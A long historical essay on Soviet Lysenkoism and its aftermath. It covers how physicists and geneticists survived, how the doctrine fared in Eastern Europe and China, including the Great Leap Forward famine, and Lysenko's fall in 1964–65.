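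David Holloway retells a well-known story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrenti Beria asked Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the bomb project, whether physicists had to give up relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov answered that they would then have to give up the bomb too. The story reached historians second-hand, and it makes the physicists look good.

Physicists had no such protection before the war, which supports Vizgin's explanation. *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015) describes how UPTI, the physics institute in Kharkov, ceased to be a leading centre. In September 1937 the participants in a conference on nuclear physics assured Stalin that spies and saboteurs had got into their institutes. By March 1949 Stalin needed the physicists, because the first Soviet bomb test was still five months away.

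Cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, had no military use, so it helps test whether the bomb alone protected physics from a purge. If it did, cosmologists should have suffered as geneticists did. Party philosophers held that the universe was infinite and eternal, and they attacked the theory of an expanding universe as disguised religion. Astronomers and physicists meeting in Leningrad in December 1948 condemned the theory. According to Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, Soviet scientists proposed no models of the universe as a whole between 1934 and 1958. They discussed Western models in textbooks, but as mathematics rather than as possible descriptions of the real universe.

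*Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) concludes that the protection physicists gained from work on the bomb did not extend to cosmologists for thirty years. Kragh finds no purge in astronomy, however, and no one in the field with Lysenko's power. Cosmologists mostly dropped the subject and worked on something safer. The bomb therefore helps explain why physicists could go on using modern theories, but a science could escape a purge like that of 1948 without that protection.

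Astronomers and physicists also faced weaker opponents than geneticists did. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, traces the attack on physics to lecturers at Moscow University who envied their colleagues in the Academy. The war had widened the gap between them, because the government evacuated the two groups to different places and Academy scientists then made their names in military research. The lecturers accused the Academy scientists of idealism, but were not good enough at philosophy to prove it, so they turned to accusing them of fawning on foreign science. Party leaders supported only the second charge. The lecturers had nothing comparable to Lysenko's personal backing from Stalin, his promise of more grain, or his followers ready to take over the institutes.

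Stalin and Beria could also check physicists' work more easily than agronomists'. When branching wheat failed, Stalin blamed the choice of fields, but a bomb that did not explode would have been much harder to explain away. They also had evidence from abroad. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) quotes a 1945 report in which the project's leaders said they had at first mainly studied secret material on foreign research and checked it by calculation. The Americans had shown that such a weapon worked. American farmers had shown that hybrid maize worked too, but Lysenko could tell Soviet leaders that it was of no use, and nobody could quickly prove him wrong.

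Physicists were only partly protected from political attack. In January 1956 a department of the Central Committee accused several leading theorists of incompetence after a session in honour of relativity. *Cosmology* (2026) notes that three of them later won Nobel prizes. By 1956 such an accusation had little effect, and some physicists were using their influence to help geneticists.

### Genetics laboratories in physics institutes

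Several bomb scientists signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko, and physicists also had a professional reason to want geneticists nearby. The bomb programme exposed workers to radiation, and weapons tests spread radioactive dust. After Muller's work with X-rays, other experimenters found that the number of mutations rises roughly in proportion to the dose. Estimating the harm to future children required measuring how many mutations a given dose produces, which Lysenko's followers could not do because they denied that genes exist.

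Borinskaya and colleagues date the first genetics laboratories in the Academy's physics institutes to 1956–57. Dubinin opened one for radiation genetics at the Institute of Biophysics. Iosif Rapoport, who had refused to recant in 1948, returned to science in 1957 at the Institute of Chemical Physics, where he resumed his work on chemicals that cause mutations. In 1958 Kurchatov added a radiobiology department to his atomic energy institute and took in geneticists.

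Names such as "biophysics" and "radiobiology" were accurate enough and drew little attention. More importantly, the directors of these institutes controlled their own budgets and appointments, so they could hire geneticists without the approval of Lysenko's academy.

The Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk in 1957 under similar protection. It belonged to the Academy's new Siberian Division, whose founders included the mathematicians Mikhail Lavrentyev and Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev, a former deputy of Kurchatov, had worked on separating uranium for the bomb. The founders made Dubinin the institute's first director. Because the institute was new, he could fill every post with people who accepted genetics, while a reformer in an old department had to wait for Lysenko's appointees to leave.

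Sobolev also defended genetics in public. At a conference on the philosophy of science in October 1958, he and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov rejected the idea that heredity adapts to conditions without selection. Sobolev said that nobody could call one atomic bomb idealist and another materialist. Kutateladze notes that the conference proceedings were cleared for printing in October 1959, less than four months after Khrushchev publicly rebuked the Siberian leaders for appointing Dubinin.

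### Belyaev's foxes

Dmitri Belyaev, who succeeded Dubinin as director, had lost a post at a Moscow fur-breeding laboratory in 1948 because he supported genetics. During the 1950s he presented his genetic work as research on animal physiology, according to Lyudmila Trut, who later ran his best-known experiment with him. Fur farms had reason to welcome such research because frightened foxes bite their keepers and are hard to breed.

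Simpson (2020) describes in *Fear and Foxes* how Belyaev and Trut bred the tamest foxes from fur farms with each other, then did the same with the tamest of each new generation. They also bred a separate line from the most aggressive foxes and avoided close inbreeding in both lines.

Breeders can predict the result of such selection with a simple formula:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, *h*² is the share of the variation that parents pass on to their young, and *R* is the expected change in the next generation. If the parents score 2 points above average for tameness and *h*² is one third, the kits should average about 0.7 points more than the previous generation. These small gains accumulate over many generations.

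To test whether tame mothers taught their kits to be calm, the researchers swapped newborn kits between tame and aggressive mothers. The kits grew up to behave like their genetic parents rather than their foster mothers. This was evidence against Lysenko's central claim that upbringing reshapes heredity, and it came from a programme that officials could regard as a service to the fur trade.

Belyaev's farm foxes descended partly from Canadian animals that already bred well in captivity. Some of the physical changes in his foxes, such as white spots, may have come from those ancestors rather than from selection for tameness. Simpson is therefore more cautious than popular accounts, which often say that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs within a few decades.

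### Credit for other people's varieties

Scientists like Lukyanenko and Belyaev kept their skills, their animals and their seed by describing their work in politically acceptable terms. But an official who believed those descriptions would misjudge which methods worked.

Ivan Benediktov, who ran the agriculture ministry for much of the time between 1938 and 1958, called Lukyanenko a devoted pupil of Lysenko in an interview published in 1989. He also claimed in the interview that varieties bred by Lysenko and his supporters still dominated the country's fields. Tauger found no sign that Lukyanenko had ever studied or worked with Lysenko. Lukyanenko's 1934 study of rust cited Vavilov and not Lysenko. People who knew Lukyanenko say he kept Vavilov's books on view in his office, though most of these people came from his own institute and may have wanted to protect its reputation.

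Benediktov may not have believed everything he said, since he had his own record to defend. If he did believe it, Lukyanenko's disguise had misled the minister who most needed to know how the country's best wheats were bred.

Suppose breeders release ten good varieties, eight produced by ordinary crossing and two by Lysenko's methods. If all the breeders credit Lysenko, the ministry's records show ten successes for him and none for his opponents. His failures hardly appear in the records, because a wheat that yields badly is never approved. The ministry then has no practical reason to bring back genetics.

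In August 1948 Lukyanenko credited his wheat to Michurinist biology, and he was still at Krasnodar five years later when Bezostaia-4 was ready. A breeder who told the truth might have lost his station, and would have corrected only one entry in a list of successes credited to it.

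## Why the doctrine fared differently in other countries

Soviet breeders who relied on genetics had to hide it, but in East Germany the president of the agricultural academy opposed Lysenko openly. After August 1948, almost all socialist countries required teachers to cover Michurinist biology, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. Harper's claim that the near-total destruction of Soviet genetics extended to Eastern Europe and China is roughly right for China in the early 1950s, but much less so for East Germany.

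### East Germany

*Moscow 1955* (Hoßfeld, Simunek and Levit, 2023) reports that East Germany's ruling party often instructed its members at universities to support Lysenko. Other biologists supported him without instructions because they believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, connected Mendel with Nazi race doctrine, or wanted promotion. Many universities dropped their genetics lectures for several years and taught "Creative Darwinism", another name for Lysenko's doctrine.

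Historians differ on how far the doctrine spread. Borinskaya and colleagues name Georg Schneider, a Jena zoologist who had returned from exile in the Soviet Union, as almost the only researcher who tried to demonstrate it, using axolotls, a type of salamander. Hoßfeld and colleagues also list centres of support in Berlin, Halle and Leipzig. Both accounts may be right, since lecturing on the doctrine was much easier than producing experiments that supported it.

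The doctrine's main opponent in East Germany was Hans Stubbe, who directed a crop plant institute at Gatersleben and was professor of genetics at Halle. In 1951 he became the first president of the new German Academy of Agricultural Sciences, a post equivalent to Lysenko's in Moscow. The Nazis had dismissed Stubbe from an earlier job in 1936, which made it harder to portray him as a race theorist.

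Between 1949 and 1960 Stubbe's staff ran many experiments on the disputed questions, including whether grafting changes a plant's heredity. Their results supported Mendel, and other researchers could reproduce them. The staff also showed that Lysenko's side had often worked carelessly and with contaminated material. Contamination could also explain Lysenko's grafted tomatoes of 1948.

In 1955 Schneider and his colleague Werner Otto visited Lysenko's experimental farm with an East German delegation. Otto wrote in his notes that the fertiliser plots looked striking but in no way met the requirements of an exact experiment. Lysenko's staff had measured the soil's acidity but not its nutrients. Lysenko also told the visitors that vernalization, which the Soviet government had once ordered across the country, was necessary only where a crop might otherwise fail to ripen.

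Hoßfeld and colleagues conclude that Stubbe and his allies kept Lysenkoism out of the academies' research institutes until it collapsed in the Soviet Union. They had less influence over schools, where textbooks included the doctrine until the early 1960s. The government also had a practical reason not to drive out good scientists, who could leave through West Berlin until August 1961.

### Poland and Czechoslovakia

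The Polish authorities imposed Michurinist biology by administrative order, and Party biologists such as the ecologist Kazimierz Petrusewicz promoted it. The botanist Wacław Gajewski was one of the few who opposed it in 1948. The authorities kept him away from students but let him continue his research on *Geum*, a group of wild plants related to the rose.

In 1956 a reformist leadership took over the Polish Party, and articles advocating the doctrine disappeared from the press. The University of Warsaw made Gajewski a lecturer, and in 1958 he became head of Poland's first genetics department. The ban had lasted only about eight years, so Poland still had experienced geneticists who could resume teaching.

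Czechoslovakia had a stronger tradition of genetics to suppress, because Mendel had done his pea experiments in Brno. Jaroslav Kříženecký, an animal geneticist there, lost his university post and later went to prison. The microbiologist Ivan Málek, who was influential in the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, supported Lysenko.

Milan Hašek, a Czech follower of Lysenko, made an important discovery while testing the doctrine. In the early 1950s he joined the blood vessels of pairs of chick embryos to see whether shared blood would mix their heredity, as Lysenko said sap did in grafted plants. When the birds grew up, they did not make antibodies against each other's blood cells. Hašek first took this as support for Lysenko. Meanwhile, Peter Medawar's group in London had found that mice exposed to foreign cells before birth later tolerate grafts of the same tissue. Hašek later accepted that his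 chicks showed this immune tolerance and not a change in heredity.

By the late 1950s most Czechoslovak biologists had a low opinion of Lysenkoism, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, though one enthusiast, Novák, spent the rest of his life trying to reconcile it with modern evolutionary theory. In 1965 Brno hosted an international symposium in Mendel's honour.

### Hungary

Under Hungary's science plan of about 1950, biologists were to follow Michurin, Lysenko and the Soviet soil scientist Vasily Williams. In *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology*, Szabó (2014) used the Hungarian Academy's archives to trace what happened at one institute. Its director, the geneticist Barna Győrffy, wanted to call it the Genetic Institute, but in 1949 the government named it the Agrobiological Institute and made it study hybrids produced by grafting.

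Ivan Glushchenko, a close colleague of Lysenko's, came to Budapest in 1952 and talked with the young biologist Miklós Müller. In *A liszenkóizmus utolsó évei és feltámasztása napjainkban* ("The last years of Lysenkoism and its revival today"), Müller (2017) recalls Glushchenko telling him that a scientist must want a result to get it. Lysenko had once given a geneticist the same answer, adding that he needed only staff who got the results he required. By that standard, a failed replication counted against the scientist who attempted it.

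Hungarian scientists began criticising the policy at Academy meetings in 1953. The next year the Academy moved Győrffy's institute to its biology and medicine section, gave it the name he wanted and let it resume genetic research. In June 1956 Győrffy mocked the habit of quoting authorities as "citatology" and said no Hungarian graft hybrid met the standards of a genetic experiment. The maize breeder Endre Papp complained that dogma had held back work on hybrids, although his own hybrid from inbred lines had won state approval in 1953.

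Borinskaya and colleagues write that Hungary began removing Lysenkoism in 1953, but Szabó found that it came back. Two years after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, Sándor Rajki, a plant breeder trained in the Soviet Union, argued at an Academy meeting that both schools of genetics should go on experimenting. The chairman concluded that there was one science of genetics with two methods. After an inspection in April 1959, the Genetic Institute had to change some staff and add Michurinist topics to its programme.

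Lysenko visited in January 1960 and spoke to a full hall at the Academy, which had sent him more than 200 questions. Sándor Igali, a colleague of Győrffy, remembered the talk as a fiasco. The Academy gave up the doctrine in 1965–66, after Lysenko's fall.

Witnesses disagreed about how much force the Hungarian authorities had used. In a 1966 report, the Academy denied that the authorities had seriously restricted anyone over genetics. Győrffy objected in a letter, calling the measures of 1959 "dictatorially administrative", but he wrote on the back of it that the dispute had not really stopped biologists from working. Igali later described threats and dismissals across Hungarian biology. Szabó suggests that Győrffy's institute was unusually peaceful because he was too well known abroad to replace.

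### Romania and Bulgaria

In 1948 Romania's new government reorganised the country's Academy and removed about a hundred members. The Academy's president, the plant pathologist Traian Săvulescu, supported Michurinist biology, and no opponent seems to have held a position like Stubbe's. The doctrine survived until the mid-1960s. By then Romania's leaders were openly distancing themselves from Moscow, so Soviet pressure alone does not explain why the doctrine lasted.

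Bulgaria also persecuted geneticists. Doncho Kostov, who had signed the 1936 article against Lysenko before returning home from the USSR, came under attack in 1949 and died that summer.

### The ban on genetics in China

Lysenko had supporters among the Chinese Communists before they took power in 1949. One of them, Le Tianyu, took charge of Beijing Agricultural University, where the geneticist C. C. Li taught. Li had hoped to serve the new state and translated Lysenko's *Heredity and Its Variability*, but he left Beijing in March 1950. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* quotes him as saying that a geneticist had to declare loyalty to Lysenkoism or escape.

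The Party removed Le in 1952, partly because of how he had treated his colleagues, but it kept the doctrine. That June it used its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, to tell biologists to follow Michurin, and universities stopped teaching genetics.

In May 1956 the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda chief, Lu Dingyi, said that natural science has no class character. That August, geneticists and Michurinists debated for two weeks in Qingdao, after which universities could teach both views. Lysenko had lost his academy presidency in April, which made the change easier. According to Chinese accounts, Mao Zedong had also asked officials to study remarks by Kurt Hager, an East German Party official, who regretted that his side had praised Lysenko and rejected Mendel.

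The geneticists' freedom did not last. In 1957 the Party began a campaign against "rightists", and geneticists suffered along with other scientists.

### Deep ploughing and close planting

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and raise its harvests. Officials merged farms into huge communes and pressed them to adopt an eight-point programme. The programme included sensible aims such as better seed and irrigation, but also deep ploughing and close planting.

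Deep ploughing drew partly on the methods of Terenty Maltsev, a Soviet farmer whose work Lysenko had supported. Every few years Maltsev loosened the soil to 40 or 50 centimetres without turning it over. Some Chinese communes dug down a metre or more, which could bury the fertile topsoil. A hectare dug to one metre contains 10,000 cubic metres of earth, so a worker who moves five cubic metres a day would need 2,000 days.

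Close planting matched Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. In *Hungry Ghosts* (1996), the journalist Jasper Becker reports that farmers in southern China usually planted about 150 rice seedlings per square metre. Officials had them plant at least 600 in 1958 and at least 1,200 in 1959.

A rice grain weighs about 25 milligrams, so planting 150 seedlings per square metre requires roughly 38 kilograms of seed per hectare, and planting 1,200 requires 300 kilograms. The average rice yield in 1957 was about 2,700 kilograms per hectare. Even if crowding did no harm, the denser planting would therefore use 11 per cent of such a harvest as seed, compared with 1.4 per cent at the lower density.

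Crowding did harm, as it had with branching wheat. But closer spacing can help farmers who have planted too thinly, so an official might have seen good results at first and then gone too far without knowing anything about Lysenko. Lysenko had also expected most of the oak seedlings in a cluster to die, while Chinese officials hoped for grain from every rice plant.

### Harvest reports and the famine

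Chinese communes competed to announce record harvests, which people called "launching satellites", after Sputnik. A county in Guangxi claimed 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare after moving in ripe plants from other fields. Fields like this seemed to prove that close planting worked, and they also inflated the harvest reports officials used to decide how much grain to collect.

If a commune harvests 100 tonnes but reports 200, and owes the state 30 per cent of the reported harvest, it hands over 60 tonnes and keeps 40. An honest report would have left it with 70.

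The state later revised its harvest figures for these years:

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Area sown with grain (million hectares) | Yield (kg per hectare) | Share the state collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 134 | 1,460 | 25% |
| 1958 | 200 | 128 | 1,570 | 29% |
| 1959 | 170 | 116 | 1,470 | 40% |
| 1960 | 144 | 122 | 1,170 | 36% |

China's 1959 grain harvest was 13 per cent smaller than that of 1957, although the yield per hectare was almost the same. Farms had sown less land, partly because Mao expected the new methods to produce so much grain that China could leave fields empty. Belief in the methods may therefore have reduced the harvest that year more than the methods themselves did. In 1960 the yield fell too, but by then farm workers were starving, so the drop does not measure the effect of deep ploughing or close planting.

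Estimates of deaths in the Chinese famine range from about 15 million to 55 million. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) attributed a third of the fall in grain output between 1958 and 1961 to the transfer of labour and other resources from farming to industry, and another 28 per cent to state collections that left farm workers too hungry to work well. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) concluded that China had enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation, but that the state collected it too inflexibly. Becker gives Lysenko's ideas a larger role than the economists do. The economists' findings make it hard to blame Lysenko for most of the deaths, as some popular accounts do.

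China lifted its ban on genetics two years before the Great Leap Forward, but this did not protect its farms. Testing close planting required an agronomist with a few plots and an official willing to wait for the results, and after the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, agronomists had good reason to keep quiet.

### Comparing the countries

The historians William deJong-Lambert and Nikolai Krementsov, whom Szabó quotes, object to accounts that attribute everything to the "hand of Moscow". Soviet influence explains why so many countries adopted the doctrine within a few years, but it explains less about how long each country kept it.

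| Country | Geneticists in the early 1950s | When official support ended |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Stubbe headed the agricultural academy | Early 1960s in schoolbooks; little support in research |
| Poland | Gajewski could do research but not teach | 1956 |
| Hungary | Győrffy ran an institute with a Michurinist programme | 1965–66, after a break in the mid-1950s |
| Czechoslovakia | Kříženecký lost his university post | Faded from the late 1950s |
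| Romania | No prominent opponent with an institute | Mid-1960s |
| China | Universities taught no genetics from 1952 | 1956 |

Local patrons probably explain some of the differences. Rajki helped revive the doctrine in Hungary when political conditions were in his favour, and Mao could end China's ban on genetics without waiting for Moscow to restore the field.

Geneticists who kept an institute could go on producing evidence, as Stubbe did. But East German leaders may have left him in place partly because they did not care much about Lysenko. Timing also helped Eastern Europe. Soviet geneticists had lost most of their institutes by 1941, while Stubbe and Győrffy still had theirs when the campaign reached them.

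In Japan, the doctrine's supporters could not fire their opponents. Borinskaya and colleagues write that left-wing Japanese scientists saw it as advanced science, and that specialists discussed it seriously until the mid-1950s. A few authors continued to publish about it for another twenty years, but geneticists kept their laboratories.

Six countries are too few to separate the effects of foreign pressure, a local patron and a surviving expert, because the presence or absence of each gives eight combinations. The Soviet Union also influenced all six countries, and they influenced one another. Hager's remarks, for example, had an influence in China. Poland and China both changed course in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin, so they should not count as two independent cases.

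## How Lysenko's hold ended, 1952 to 1965, and what outlasted it

Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL in April 1956, the year Poland and China gave up his doctrine, but he regained the post in 1961. Soviet scientists challenged him repeatedly from 1952, but he lost his power for good only after the Party leadership removed Khrushchev.

### Wheat that turned into rye

Stalin allowed the first criticism of Lysenko. In 1951 Isaak Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, lost all his posts and the Party expelled him. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Stalin then supposedly said Lysenko should be forced to "love criticism". In 1952, with Stalin's permission, the *Botanicheskii zhurnal* ("Botanical Journal") printed an article against Lysenko's theory of species. Its author, Nikolai Turbin, had been a supporter of Lysenko. In 1948 he had taken over the genetics department at Leningrad University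 from Mikhail Lobashev, whom the authorities had dismissed.

Lysenko taught that one species can arise inside another in a single leap, so that a wheat plant might bear a few grains of rye. Bread wheat has 42 chromosomes and rye has 14, so the grain would have to lose two thirds of its chromosomes and remake the others. Rye seed easily gets mixed into wheat, which explains most such finds. Lysenko had developed this theory mainly after 1948, so a critic could attack it without directly disputing the address the Central Committee had approved.

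After Stalin's death the Central Committee allowed a wider discussion, and dozens of critical articles followed, first on Lysenko's views on species and then on the rest of his doctrine. One of his followers had reported that a hornbeam tree had produced a hazel branch, but a critic found that somebody had grafted it on.

Vladimir Aleksandrov (1993), in *Трудные годы советской биологии* ("Difficult Years of Soviet Biology"), describes a dispute in early 1954 over a doctoral thesis from Lysenko's institute. Its author, V. S. Dmitriev, claimed that crops produce their own weeds: rye produces brome grass, oats produce wild oats, and sunflowers produce the parasite that lives on their roots. The botanist S. S. Stankov wrote a negative review, and on 13 February the presidium of the national degree commission rejected the thesis. A week later Lysenko spoke for Dmitriev at a full meeting of the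 commission, which awarded Dmitriev the degree. Stankov then complained in *Pravda*, and the commission reversed its decision.

The commission had good reason to reject Dmitriev's thesis, because a weed seed in a sack of oats could explain his result. But it already had Stankov's review when it gave Dmitriev his degree. It changed its mind after the country's main newspaper printed Stankov's letter, which readers would have taken as a sign that the Party no longer protected Lysenko.

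The critics also reported new experiments. In 1955 the botanist Daniil Lebedev summarised Hans Stubbe's East German grafting experiments in the *Botanicheskii zhurnal*. Stubbe's staff had raised many thousands of tomato plants and found no case in which the seedlings inherited a change caused by grafting. Researchers in Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and England got the same result.

The geneticist Yuly Kerkis had found this out in the late 1930s at Vavilov's institute, and Lysenko had driven him out for it. In memoirs published only in 1988, Kerkis accused Ivan Glushchenko, Lysenko's chief specialist in grafting, of fraud. Kerkis had photographed a cluster of five tomatoes on a grafted shoot. The plant it was grafted onto had altered two of them, but such changes are common and are not inherited. Glushchenko printed the photograph in his 1948 book with a caption describing the plant as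 the fifth generation grown from seed after a graft on an aubergine.

None of this changed farm policy. In January 1955 the Central Committee ordered farms to sow all their maize from hybrid seed within two or three years. Aleksandrov says the committee meant Lysenko's crosses between ordinary varieties, not the American crosses between inbred lines, which raised yields by 25 to 30 per cent. In his annual report, Aleksandr Oparin, who headed the Academy of Sciences' biology division, still praised the August 1948 session as a turning point. Criticism of Lysenko had meanwhile disappeared from the Party press.

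### The letters of 1955

Aleksandrov, a cell biologist, had lost his laboratory in 1950 and spent about 18 months without a post. In March 1952 the president of the Academy appointed him to the Botanical Institute in Leningrad, ignoring the rules on competitive appointments. Aleksandrov needed the approval of several offices, and Glushchenko helped him, apparently because Glushchenko's wife came from Aleksandrov's home town.

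At the institute Aleksandrov met Lebedev, who proposed a joint letter to the Party leadership. They wrote it with the geneticist Yuri Olenov. This form of protest was risky because the authorities welcomed collective letters that supported a policy but suspected organised opposition behind any that criticised one. Lebedev and Olenov were Party members, which may have helped.

The letter, 21 typed pages long, listed Lysenko's failed farming methods, explained what he had done to genetics and Darwinism, and argued that he gave material to anti-Soviet propaganda abroad. To show the financial cost of the damage, it quoted American figures according to which hybrid maize had earned the United States enough in a few years to pay for the development of the atomic bomb.

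They collected signatures from the most influential people first. Pavel Baranov, director of the Botanical Institute and a Party member, signed first, followed by Dmitri Nasonov, a leading cell biologist, and then the Party secretary of the Zoological Institute. Later signatories could see those names. Aleksandrov tells a similar story about an academician who refused to sign a letter on biology in the early 1960s. A few days later somebody brought him the same letter by mistake, with two well-known signatures on it, and he signed at once.

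Arrests had once raised the risk for critics who kept talking, but a joint letter lowered it for each person who signed. If the authorities wanted to punish three signatories as an example, each signatory's risk would be 30 per cent on a list of ten but 1 per cent on a list of 300. The letter also made the critics harder to replace, because a minister could find substitutes for three biologists more easily than for the heads of most of the country's biological institutes.

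Historians usually say about 300 scientists signed the letter, and Borinskaya and colleagues list physicists among them. Aleksandrov counts 297 signatures on the biologists' letter and describes two separate statements supporting it. Twenty-four physicists and chemists signed one, including Pyotr Kapitsa, Igor Tamm, Lev Landau and Andrei Sakharov, and 13 mathematicians signed the other. If nobody signed twice, 334 people signed in all. Some had helped to impose Lysenko's doctrine a few years earlier. One professor asked to have his name removed, and the organisers agreed but did not keep his withdrawal secret.

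The biologists sent their letter on 11 October 1955. Khrushchev reportedly called it outrageous, but nobody went to prison for it. Soon afterwards, 26 soil scientists, agronomists and fertiliser specialists sent another letter, about Lysenko's compost mixtures.

The biologists had made six demands:

| Demand | Result by the end of 1956 |
|---|---|
| A public statement that Lysenko's 1948 address expressed his own views and not a Party directive | None |
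| Genetics, cell biology and modern Darwinism restored in research, breeding and teaching | A few laboratories, mostly inside physics institutes |
| Enough new specialists trained to catch up with other countries | Very little |
| New leaders for VASKhNIL | Pavel Lobanov replaced Lysenko |
| New leaders for the Academy's biology division and its Institute of Genetics | Vladimir Engelhardt replaced Oparin, but Lysenko kept the institute |
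| New editors for biological journals and the national encyclopedia | None |

Lobanov was an official, not a biologist, and had chaired the August 1948 session, so Aleksandrov thinks Lysenko's resignation made no difference to VASKhNIL. Engelhardt's appointment mattered more because he was a distinguished biochemist who had never worked with Lysenko, and he now had a say over the Academy's biological institutes.

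Lysenko's opinions had not changed by 1956. On 7 April, three years after Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, he told an audience in Odessa that heredity was a matter for biologists and that chemists should not stick their noses into it.

### The reversal of 1958 and 1959

Khrushchev shared power with several rivals in 1955, but he defeated most of them in 1957 and became head of government in March 1958. He then had less need to compromise. In December 1958 *Pravda* attacked the *Botanicheskii zhurnal* for its campaign against Lysenko, and Khrushchev complained about the journal's editors at a Central Committee meeting. The Academy then replaced the editor, Vladimir Sukachev, and much of his board. Engelhardt lost his position as head of the biology division in 1959.

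The journal had become the most important place to publish evidence against Lysenko. His opponents could still write to the authorities, but other scientists did not see those letters, so they could not check the experiments described in them. Nobody claimed that the evidence from Stubbe's tomatoes or the grafted hornbeam had turned out to be wrong.

Kutateladze notes that in a speech to the Central Committee on 29 June 1959, Khrushchev praised Lysenko, said that Nikolai Dubinin had contributed little to science, and reprimanded the Siberian leaders for making Dubinin director of the new genetics institute in Novosibirsk. Dubinin was among the country's best-known geneticists, and Khrushchev's own party had closed his laboratory for eight years.

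Dubinin soon lost the post, but Belyaev succeeded him and the institute, which had the largest group of geneticists in the country, survived. The biologists Lee Dugatkin and Lyudmila Trut write in *How to Tame a Fox* (2017) that Khrushchev visited Novosibirsk in 1959 and was angry enough to close the institute, but that his daughter Rada, a journalist who knew some biology, changed his mind. Trut worked for Belyaev for decades, so the story may be partly institute legend.

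### Lysenko's second presidency

Lysenko became president of VASKhNIL again in 1961. *Valetieteilijä Lysenko ja suomalaiset* (Saura 2011), a Finnish article on how Finland's far-left press covered Lysenko, gives his two terms as 1938–56 and 1961–62. He left the second time on grounds of health. Mikhail Olshansky, a close follower, succeeded him, so Lysenko's group kept control of the academy.

In these years Soviet leaders treated genetics and Lysenko as separate questions. Aleksandrov found it strange that officials had become friendlier to genetics but no less friendly to Lysenko. In 1963 Lobashev, who had returned to Leningrad University, published the first Soviet genetics textbook since 1948. That same year a Party and government resolution on biology again gave Michurinist doctrine a leading place, and some breeders still had orders to ignore the genetics that students could now learn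 in Leningrad.

The policy made some sense from Khrushchev's point of view. Physicists needed geneticists to study radiation, and molecular biology brought prestige. Neither required him to admit that his adviser on farming was wrong.

### The vote on Nuzhdin

In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences met to elect new full members. One candidate was Nikolai Nuzhdin, a geneticist by training who had worked with Lysenko for decades and defended him in foreign journals. In January 1939 he had also signed a *Pravda* article, "No Place for False Scientists in the Academy of Sciences". It linked the biologist Nikolai Koltsov, who had an interest in eugenics, with fascism, and Koltsov soon lost the institute he had directed since 1917.

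The Academy's biologists had already approved Nuzhdin. The full assembly normally confirmed such choices with little discussion, but Engelhardt objected that Nuzhdin had done too little of scientific value. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, went much further. He held Nuzhdin and Lysenko responsible for the "shameful backwardness of Soviet biology" and for the dismissal, arrest and death of real scientists. Tamm also spoke against Nuzhdin. Lysenko, who was in the hall, protested.

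The members voted by secret ballot. Accounts of the count differ slightly, but about two dozen supported Nuzhdin and well over a hundred opposed him.

The assembly could do this because the Academy of Sciences chose its own members and voted by secret ballot, two rules that VASKhNIL had lost. The government had appointed 35 members of VASKhNIL by decree just before the 1948 session. The secret ballot meant that academicians could agree with Sakharov without needing his courage, whereas every speaker in 1948 had stood up in front of Lysenko, several hundred of his supporters and a stenographer.

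Olshansky attacked Sakharov in a farming newspaper that August. Khrushchev was furious and reportedly threatened to break up the Academy. But the academicians had kept only one man out of it. Lysenko still ran the Institute of Genetics and his experimental farm, and his followers still ran VASKhNIL.

### The inspection at Gorki Leninskie

On 14 October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev. His colleagues complained mainly about his constant reorganisations, bad harvests and his habit of making decisions alone. His support for Lysenko was at most a minor complaint. Within weeks newspapers printed criticism of Lysenko, and early in 1965 the Academy dismissed him as director of the Institute of Genetics.

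The Academy, together with the agriculture ministry and VASKhNIL, also sent a commission to Lysenko's farm at Gorki Leninskie, outside Moscow. Its members included specialists in livestock and farm economics. They spent several weeks there in early 1965 and worked largely from the farm's own accounts, field records and herd books, in which staff had recorded each cow's parents, milk yield and butterfat.

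Lysenko's main project by then was a herd of cows that would give plenty of rich milk. Jersey cattle are small, but their milk is unusually fatty. Lysenko crossed Jersey bulls with bigger cows and fed the pregnant cows generously, believing that the embryo would then take after the larger breed in size and the Jersey in butterfat. He also said that the crossbred bulls would pass on the high fat content when mated with ordinary cows, and that it would not decline in later generations.

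Geneticists expected it to decline. Many genes affect butterfat, each of them slightly, so a calf usually ends up near the average of its parents' breeds. Suppose that Jerseys give milk with 5.5 per cent fat and the local breed 3.7 per cent. The expected figures are then:

| Share of Jersey ancestry | Expected fat content if many genes add up | Lysenko's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.6% | High |
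| One quarter | 4.2% | Still high |
| One eighth | 3.9% | Still high |

The commission could use the herd books to decide between the two views without a new experiment, because the cows had different shares of Jersey ancestry. It found that the milk's fat content fell as the Jersey share did.

The average milk yield per cow had also dropped by roughly a third in about ten years. A dairy farm earns money from the total amount of fat as well as from its percentage. A cow that gives 6,000 kilograms of milk a year at 3.8 per cent fat produces 228 kilograms of butterfat. A crossbred successor that gives 4,000 kilograms at 5 per cent produces only 200.

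A farm can also raise the average fat content of its milk by selling the cows whose milk has the least fat, so the records of individual animals were much more informative than the averages Lysenko had shown visitors.

The commission found much the same thing about the crops as the East German visitors had ten years earlier. The fields looked good, but Lysenko had no properly matched plots to show that his mixtures of manure, soil and mineral fertiliser were responsible. Gorki Leninskie got more manure, machinery and labour than an ordinary farm could get, and would probably have had good harvests with any sensible method.

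The three organisations discussed the report at a joint meeting in September 1965, and the Academy's journal published it that autumn. Lysenko rejected its findings. By then many farms had bought crossbred bulls from him. One bull can father thousands of calves by artificial insemination, so breeders needed years to restore some of the herds.

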